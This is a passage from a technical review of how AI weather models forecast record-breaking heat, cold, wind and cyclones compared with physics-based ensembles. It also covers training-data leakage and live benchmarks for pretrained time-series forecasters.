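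The study compares the AI models GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all weather in 2020, every AI model had a lower RMSE than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and FuXi also had a lower RMSE for temperature at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and smaller after day five. Results for 2018 were similar.

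The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, while HRES had a much smaller bias. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

They also tested an operational version of GraphCast, which its developers had fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses (ECMWF's best estimates of the atmosphere's state at a given time) from 2016 to 2021. HRES still forecast the 2020 records more accurately, even though the fine-tuning data included that year. This suggests that GraphCast underestimates how extreme records are for some reason other than a lack of exposure to them.

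### How squared error mutes extremes

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the cause is the training loss. The AI models in the comparison each give a single forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimize squared error, while Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimize absolute error. The average of the possible outcomes has the lowest expected squared error, and it is less extreme than the most extreme of those outcomes.

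Suppose a city's record high is 40°C. Five days ahead, all available information gives an 80% chance of 36°C and a 20% chance of 42°C. The average is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 42 = 37.2°C. The table compares four ways of forecasting many such days. The single run is one of the two outcomes, drawn at random with those probabilities, like one physics-based simulation of a chaotic atmosphere.

| Forecast | MSE, all days | MSE, record days | Days with a record forecast |
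|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 37.2°C | 5.76 | 23.04 | 0% |
| Always 36°C | 7.20 | 36.00 | 0% |
| Always 42°C | 28.80 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Single run | 11.52 | 28.80 | 20% |

Suppose that under the same weather conditions, the temperature reaches a record 42°C one day in five and 36°C on the other days. A model trained to minimize squared error forecasts the mean, 37.2°C, every time, so it never predicts the record and is 4.8°C too low on record days. It would make the same forecast even if it estimated the probability of 42°C exactly, so the error is not a failure to extrapolate. A model trained to minimize absolute error forecasts the median, 36°C, which is 6°C too low on record days.

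As with low glucose, scoring only the days that broke a record favors models that raise false alarms, because a model that forecasts 42°C every day isn't penalized for the cooler days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they found the same ranking on cases that both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast as records.

The growing error has a similar explanation. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the old record is 40°C and the possible temperatures form a bell curve with a mean of 41°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. The average forecast is 41°C, which is 1°C too low if the outcome is 42°C and 3°C too low if it is 44°C. The error grows with the margin by which the outcome beats the old record, even though the forecast is also above that record, so no cap is involved.

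But averaging alone does not explain why HRES did better. In the table, the single run predicts the right number of records but cannot predict which days they will fall on. Its MSE on record days is higher than that of the average, and its mean forecast on those days is also 37.2°C, so it has the same bias.

Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases in 2022. They say its error on those records was lower because a single run does not shrink toward an average. But a typical single run would not become warmer just because a record was coming. Either HRES had information that the ensemble lacked, or it shared a warm tendency with the data used as the truth.

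The second possibility deserves attention because Zhang and colleagues scored the standard AI models against ERA5 and scored HRES against its own analysis. This is the convention, but they selected the heat and cold records from ERA5, and HRES's analysis seems to have been slightly less extreme at those records, which gave HRES an easier target.

### Probability forecasts of record heat

A model that forecasts a distribution avoids the problem of averaging. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Uppsala University researcher Leonardo Olivetti says that the AI models Zhang and colleagues tested belong to an older generation. Newer models produce an ensemble of possible futures, a few of which can show a record even when most do not.

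Wessel and colleagues tested two neural weather models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, generates each forecast by gradually removing noise from a random field. WeatherNext 2 is trained directly on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The researchers compared both models with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble, before and after a standard statistical correction that adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread in each grid cell using its errors from 2018 and 2019.

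The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Cut in Brier score | Records observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
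| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

About four in ten records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded the forecasts of all 50 members even 12 hours ahead, while the AI models still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. WeatherNext 2 has 64 members, which makes it slightly less likely that a record will exceed all of its forecasts, but the extra members cannot explain a difference this large.

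The corrected ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, so much of the physics-based ensemble's failure came from a bias that a simple adjustment could remove. However, the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. The AI models had better Brier scores and came closest to predicting the right number of records, which is strong evidence that they forecast record heat well in this test.

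### Changing the reference data

The result depends on what counts as a record. Wessel and colleagues used HRES's analysis as the truth but compared it with records from ERA5. In 2022 the analysis contained 795,818 record cases and ERA5 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The two datasets differ most over mountains, where the analysis has finer detail.

When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the AI models' advantage became inconsistent. The physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, but the AI models had the better score at three and a half days. The AI models did better at both lead times when the researchers checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. For records at those stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% lower than the physics-based ensemble's at three days and 19% lower at three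 and a half, while WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% lower. Between 50% and 52% of the station records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI models still missed far more records than in the main test.

Van Velthoven and colleagues show that the choice of reference also affects the earlier dispute. They repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, scoring HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against the same data. For heat and cold records from ERA5, forecast two days ahead, all three AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest RMSE when all four were scored against its own analysis. For wind records that occurred, HRES did better with either reference at every lead time. The evidence that the older AI models are worse on records is therefore much stronger for wind than for temperature.

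Their tests of four AI ensembles in 2022 gave similar results. When scored against ERA5, all four beat the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold on a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond the record. The gains at two days were 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold, and at ten days they fell to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind at two days, three models gained 16% to 19%, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse. When scored against HRES's analysis, three of the four generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at predicting heat just beyond the record.

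A model can improve its overall score without better forecasting the records that occur. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in two-day heat forecasts came from cases without a record, where it assigned less probability to a record occurring. When a record did occur, its full CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model can forecast unprecedented heat.

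Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and they state that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Their baseline for records also ends in 2017, but WeatherNext 2 trained on data through 2021, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. Some of the 2022 "records" may therefore have been no hotter than days in the model's training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by using a baseline that runs through 2021, but they also cover only 2022, and neighboring grid cells often belong to the same heat wave.

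Messori and colleagues conclude in their review that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events. They included only peer-reviewed comparisons, nearly all of which tested older models that produce a single forecast, so their conclusion does not conflict with the newer results on heat.

### Tropical cyclones in 2021–2025

Neither of these studies covers cyclones, and newer AI models have improved unevenly at forecasting them. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For each storm, they converted each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and measured the probability density at the storm's actual position.

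The table shows how often each AI model gave a storm's actual position a higher density than ECMWF's ensemble did. It includes only storms that enough members of every ensemble reproduced. FGN is the model behind WeatherNext 2.

| Years | Model | Storms compared | Better than ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 106 | 58% |
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 106 | 68% |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational | 41 | 78% |
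| 2025 | FGN | 41 | about 90% |

In this benchmark, the AI ensembles are clearly better at forecasting where a cyclone will go. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark in which a US physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles on tracks, so the ranking may depend on the models and scores. Accurate track forecasts are also weak evidence of extrapolation. Sun and colleagues point out that large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare. Their networks trained without strong cyclones also forecast the tracks well.

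In 2025, GenCast and FGN still forecast cyclone peak winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The training data, ERA5, may be part of the reason. It underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the AI models' storms resembled those in ERA5 more than those in the finer analyses used for fine-tuning. Averaging over possible futures cannot be the main reason, because both models generate each one separately.

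The models learned how wind and pressure vary together. The rank correlation between a storm's peak wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in HRES's analysis. Their storms are therefore plausible, though too weak, and a statistical correction might partly fix the weakness.

Chalumeau and colleagues tested only storms that had occurred, so the benchmark does not count cyclones that a model forecasts but that never form. They also did not remove strong storms from the training data. Nobody has yet repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment on these newer ensembles, so it is not known whether the ensembles could forecast a cyclone stronger than any in their training data.

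## Leaked test data and benchmarks scored on the future

A drop in accuracy looks larger than it is if the first score came from data the model had already trained on. This is hard to rule out for pretrained forecasters, because developers have used nearly every public dataset to train some model. In a study that checked the training data value by value, training on the test data improved a model's score by less than about 6%. Live benchmarks avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. Pretrained forecasters have mostly beaten statistical methods in these benchmarks, but the published results cover only weeks or a few months, which is too short to show how accuracy decays.

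### How test data reach a pretrained forecaster

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced the training and test datasets of 22 pretrained forecasters in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been in any model's training data. That leaves about 24 datasets on which all 22 models could be compared fairly.

Meyer and colleagues call it direct leakage when the same dataset appears in training and testing. Lag-Llama and Timer, for example, were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. Overlaps are hard to spot because archives rename, rescale and cut up the same data. One archive holds part of the Australian data under another name, with every value divided by 1,000.

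Indirect leakage occurs when a model trains on related series that cover the test dates. In an experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe, researchers held out Madrid's metro ridership and trained a model on the city's bus, road and train data. The MAE on the metro was 439 when those series stopped before the test period and 248 (43% lower) when they continued through it, although the training data included no metro readings. An operator couldn't get this improvement in practice, because the bus, road and train data for the forecast period wouldn't exist yet.

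A global shock can cause indirect leakage between countries. Meyer and colleagues trained two small Transformers, one on each of two nearly identical collections of 484 series, seven of them stock indices. In one collection the indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they ran through 2020 and included the pandemic crash. Both models forecast the S&P 500, which neither had trained on. Up to 1 May 2020, the MAE was about 190 for the model that had trained on the crash and 217 for the other. After that the two were equally accurate.

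The model trained on the crash did better in only eight of ten training runs, though Meyer and colleagues call this result unambiguous. Chance alone would produce at least eight about once in 18 tries. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned the course of this particular crash or what crashes generally look like, which a forecaster could legitimately use in the next one. Testing both models on a different crash would distinguish these explanations.

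### How much leakage raises accuracy

*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* measures the effect on forecasts of daily rainfall at US gauges. By matching values, the researchers found 299 test windows from 2010 to 2014 in the released training files of Chronos. They compared these with 300 windows from the same years at other gauges, typically about 40 km away, whose records are not in the files.

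Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. Those gauges seem harder to forecast, because five models from other developers, whose published training data do not include them, also did worse on them. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers concluded with 97.5% confidence that any advantage from having trained on the gauges was below 5.7% of Chronos's loss. The adjustment rests on assumptions they could not fully check, and the study could reliably detect only true effects of 11.5% or more.

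A second experiment suggests why the effect was small. The researchers planted copies of rainfall windows in a training set and continued training several models on it. They measured how many exposures a model needed before it fitted a planted window noticeably better than unseen windows.

- A Chronos model with 46 million parameters needed about 20 exposures to an exact copy, and one with 709 million needed 8 to 10.
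- Two TimesFM models needed about 10. They also benefited from about 20 exposures to blends of the window with other series.
- A small Moirai model showed no effect after 320.

The researchers estimate that ordinary pretraining exposes Chronos to each day of a gauge's record about once, and almost never to a whole test window. Leakage is a greater concern for TimesFM because its training makes several passes over the data.

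Other evidence points to larger effects. GIFT-Eval, the paper behind a widely used benchmark for pretrained forecasters, retrained Moirai without the benchmark's training data, and the model became less accurate on most of the affected datasets. Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%, so the rainfall result may not hold for other data. But a 6% effect would be far too small to explain why Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on San Diego Saturdays than on weekdays.

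### Detecting exposure with TSFMAudit

Most developers do not release their training files, so outsiders have to infer exposure from a model's behavior. A low error is poor evidence, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that has never seen it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, look instead at how quickly a model adapts to a dataset:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the dataset, and record the relative fall in loss, d = (ℓ₀ − ℓₜ)/ℓ₀, and the distance w that the model's weights have moved.
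2. Compute the efficiency of the adaptation, a = d/w.
3. Do the same with four reference models that have had no pretraining on time series.
4. Use logistic regression to estimate the probability of exposure from the differences and ratios between the model and the references.

Suppose a model's loss falls by 20% while its weights move by 2 units, and a reference model's weights must move by 5 units for the same fall. The loss reduction per unit of weight movement is 0.10 for the first model and 0.04 for the reference, which suggests that the first model had already been trained on the data. The comparison with reference models is necessary because any model adapts quickly to an easy dataset.

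Li and colleagues tested TSFMAudit on six forecasters and 137 datasets, using the developers' documentation to decide which datasets each model had trained on. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on exposed datasets and its accuracy on clean ones, was 0.60. Random guessing would score 0.50, and none of the simpler methods they tested exceeded 0.54. TSFMAudit can therefore support a suspicion of leakage, but it cannot establish that a particular score is clean.

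Li and colleagues also applied the detector to 50 datasets from TIME, a newer benchmark, and it cleared 292 of 300 model–dataset pairs. They take this as evidence that TIME's data are new to the models. The evidence is weak because they had set the threshold to avoid false positives, and a detector that misses most exposures would also clear nearly every pair. They had also assumed that the models had not seen the TIME datasets, and Chenghao Liu, one of Li's coauthors, helped create TIME.

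### Periodic datasets and the reasons for TIME

A score can be free of leakage and still be weak evidence of forecasting ability. Saqur and colleagues' criticism of periodic benchmarks concerns nine standard long-horizon datasets, including the ETT, Electricity, Exchange and Weather data used to test normalization. They split a series into two parts:

X(t) = P(t) + T(t), with P(t) = P(t + w)

P is a cycle of length w, such as a day or a week, and T is the trend. If the cycle is the same in the training and test periods, a model can copy P and only has to forecast T, which is usually much simpler. As evidence, Saqur and colleagues cite a 2022 critique in which one-layer linear models beat the leading Transformers of the time on all nine datasets. A later model with fewer than 1,000 parameters was also competitive.

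If they are right, these datasets also inflate degradation, because a model that mainly copies a cycle starts from a very low error.

The criticism applies less well to exchange rates, which have no comparable cycle. Pretrained forecasters also do more than copy the last cycle. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts benchmark series into eight structural types. On GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, TimesFM-3 had 30% to 49% lower error than a forecast that repeats the last season, depending on the type.

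Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built the TIME benchmark because they saw four faults in most existing benchmarks: they reuse old datasets, include faulty series, set the same horizon for very different applications, and report results by field instead of by the kind of pattern in the data. TIME has 98 tasks on 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Qiao and colleagues chose each horizon to fit the application, with help from language models and human experts.

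TIME also cleans its data. It removes series without a clear pattern, discards those that a statistical test classifies as pure noise, and replaces extreme outliers with the previous valid value. The outlier threshold is high, to preserve genuine spikes, but the cleaning may still make TIME easier to forecast than the data an operator receives. TIME's data also won't remain unseen for long, because they are now public and developers can train future models on them.

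### Leaders on the public benchmarks

In August 2026, Jain and Sen reported that TimesFM-3 ranked first among pretrained forecasters on GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench, which includes many tasks with additional input series. A rival developer's report, *t0* (2026), also puts TimesFM-3 first on GIFT-Eval, with a CRPS of 0.4557. According to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral*, published on 15 October 2026, the company's new model then ranked first on all three.

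Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), in *Timestral*, pretrained their model only on synthetic series, which rules out direct leakage at that stage, but then continued training it on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, notes that Timestral's code repository does not disclose the training data or their end date.

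### Training cutoffs and test periods

A benchmark with a single split tests each series at one point in time. With rolling cutoffs, researchers make a forecast from the data up to one date, score it, move the date forward and repeat. This shows how error changes over time, but it doesn't prevent leakage if the model's training data extend past the first cutoff. Meyer and colleagues therefore propose testing only on readings from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison.

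A temporal drift matrix adds the age of the model. Each row is a training cutoff and each column is a test period. The errors in this example are invented:

| Training data end in | Error in 2024 | Error in 2025 | Error in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 2024 | – | 12 | 15 |
| 2025 | – | – | 14 |

The first row shows that the error of the model trained through 2023 rises by 80% in two years. The last column shows that 2026 was a harder year, since even the newest model has an error of 14. The oldest model's error that year is 1.29 times as high, and newer training data could have avoided only that gap. The empty cells are test periods that the model would already have trained on.

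Yin and colleagues' study of Californian traffic fills in the first row of such a matrix with a network trained once, and the diagonal with networks retrained every year. Doing the same for a pretrained forecaster would require pretraining one architecture several times on data with different end dates. Comparing TimesFM 2.5 with TimesFM-3 can't replace this, because the architecture changed along with the data. A live benchmark of released models therefore fills in only one row per model.

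### GitHub activity in Impermanent

Impermanent, a live benchmark by Garza and colleagues, tests forecasts of activity on the software platform GitHub. The methods forecast hourly, daily, weekly and monthly counts of new issues, proposed code changes, code uploads and stars for 400 popular repositories. These counts change abruptly when a project releases a new version or suddenly becomes popular. The table shows seven of the 11 methods, with results up to 12 February 2026. Impermanent divides each error by that of a forecast that is always zero.

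| Method | Pretrained? | Median scaled MASE | Median scaled CRPS | Mean CRPS rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | Yes | 0.609 | 1.055 | 2.0 |
| TiRex | Yes | 0.757 | 2.270 | 4.2 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Yes | 0.786 | 2.153 | 4.2 |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 0.789 | 2.341 | 4.3 |
| Repeat last season | No | 1.272 | 2.950 | 9.5 |
| Optimized Theta | No | 1.522 | 2.494 | 6.1 |
| AutoETS | No | 2.802 | 2.232 | 5.9 |

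The four pretrained forecasters took the top four places overall. Their lead in point accuracy is large, and leakage is unlikely to explain it because nearly all the outcomes are newer than the models. The exception is Chronos-2's first monthly forecast, which was probably not live because the cutoff was 1 October 2025 and, according to Nicolaysen, Amazon released the model later that month.

The CRPS values are harder to interpret. A forecast with a CRPS above 1 is worse than always forecasting zero, and even TimesFM scores slightly above 1. This is odd because a distribution centered on good point forecasts should normally have a lower CRPS than its MAE. The cause may be that Garza and colleagues take the median across series separately for each measure.

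The snapshot also rests on about five cutoffs at most for each frequency. Garza and colleagues expect the ranking to change as more accumulate.

### Different rankings in LiveHouse-TS

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects live data on weather, air quality, rivers, bike hire, finance and other subjects. Seven of the 17 datasets in its registry had gaps, so the first results cover the other ten, from 1 June to 1 July 2026. The table shows average ranks among 12 methods.

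| Method | Pretrained? | RMSE rank | CRPS rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | Yes | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | Yes | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Yes | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto 1.0 | Yes | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| ARIMA | No | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Repeat last season | No | 9.00 | 10.00 |

In Wen and colleagues' comparison, most pretrained forecasters outperform classical methods, but TimesFM ranks below ARIMA on CRPS, and Toto has the worst RMSE rank of all 12 methods. The paper nevertheless concludes that pretrained forecasters consistently outperform classical methods.

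Wen and colleagues found that the live CRPS ranking nearly reverses the order on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. Among the models they compared, Chronos-2 leads all three benchmarks, followed by TiRex and TimesFM. They attribute the reversal to robustness under drift, because Moirai's error varied least from day to day. But stability cannot be the whole explanation, because Toto came second on CRPS with one of the most variable errors.

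TimesFM, Chronos-2 and TiRex have the best RMSE ranks but fall close to the classical methods on CRPS. The drop could be an artifact of scoring only their point forecasts, since Wen and colleagues treat a forecast without quantiles as a distribution with a single value. In Impermanent, the same version of TimesFM had the best CRPS by a wide margin.

Wen and colleagues' weekly rankings also conflict with their main table. In weeks 27 to 30, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and TabPFN-TS each led on CRPS at some point, but Moirai never did. If these are calendar weeks, they run from 29 June to 26 July, almost entirely after the month in the table. Either the order changed within weeks or the two rankings were calculated differently. Either way, one month is too little to show that static benchmarks rank the wrong models highest.

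### Carbon intensity in the Nordic countries

Nicolaysen compared pretrained forecasters on older and newer data from the same series. The models forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, in grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, for the next 96 hours in nine Norwegian and Swedish price zones. The baselines were SARIMA (a seasonal statistical model) and gradient-boosted decision trees. Nicolaysen registered the design and analysis code before running any pretrained model, so the results could not influence them.

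The first test has 361 daily forecasts from 2025, which may overlap with the models' training data. The second has 14 daily forecasts from 16 to 29 October 2026, after the release of every model. The errors are mean absolute percentage errors, averaged over the zones.

| Model | 2025 | October 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 6.21% | 8.01% | 29% |
| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 6.25% | 8.42% | 35% |
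| Chronos-2 | 6.40% | 8.49% | 33% |
| Decision trees | 7.35% | 9.22% | 26% |
| SARIMA | 7.56% | 9.33% | 23% |

In 2025, each pretrained model was significantly more accurate than both baselines (p < 0.0001), and each beat SARIMA in all nine zones. In October 2026 they were again ahead, by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, but Nicolaysen classifies all six comparisons as "not determined". The registered plan required a difference of at least 2.99 points, the smallest that a test with 14 forecasts was likely to detect. The advantage in 2025 was less than half that, so the second test could not have confirmed an advantage of the same size.

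Leakage should make the pretrained models' lead larger on the older data. Nicolaysen measured the lead in percentage points and found no significant difference between the two tests. But as a share of the baseline's error, the lead shrank in all six comparisons, for example from 15% to 9% for Chronos-2 against SARIMA. Leakage or aging could explain this, but so could the baselines' newer training data, since Nicolaysen retrained them on data up to October 2025 for the second test.

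The October data are also unusual. In one Norwegian zone, carbon intensity stayed at exactly 24 grams throughout, so every model except the decision trees had an error of zero. In another, more than half of the hourly values were missing, and the software had filled them in.

### Measuring decay in a live record

Live scores are strong evidence of a released model's accuracy on new data. Measuring decay also requires a matched score for the same model under its original conditions, which none of these studies has. Impermanent and LiveHouse-TS start after the models' release, and a pretrained forecaster has no single in-distribution test to use as a baseline. The Nordic study compares a full year with two weeks of autumn, so the model's age and the season could both contribute to the 29% rise for the larger Timestral model.

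Researchers could better separate the effects of a model's aging from those of harder-to-forecast periods by comparing a frozen model over several years with a baseline they refit at every cutoff. The existing records are too short for this, and they come from one software platform, ten mixed datasets and one regional power market. They also contain no known break as sharp as a lockdown.

For the Nordic series, anyone can already make a partial comparison of the same two weeks a year apart, because Nicolaysen has released all the forecasts, including those for 16 to 29 October 2025. A log of daily forecasts has also continued since registration in November 2026, and after a year it will cover every season. Most of the outcomes in the log are still unknown when the models run.
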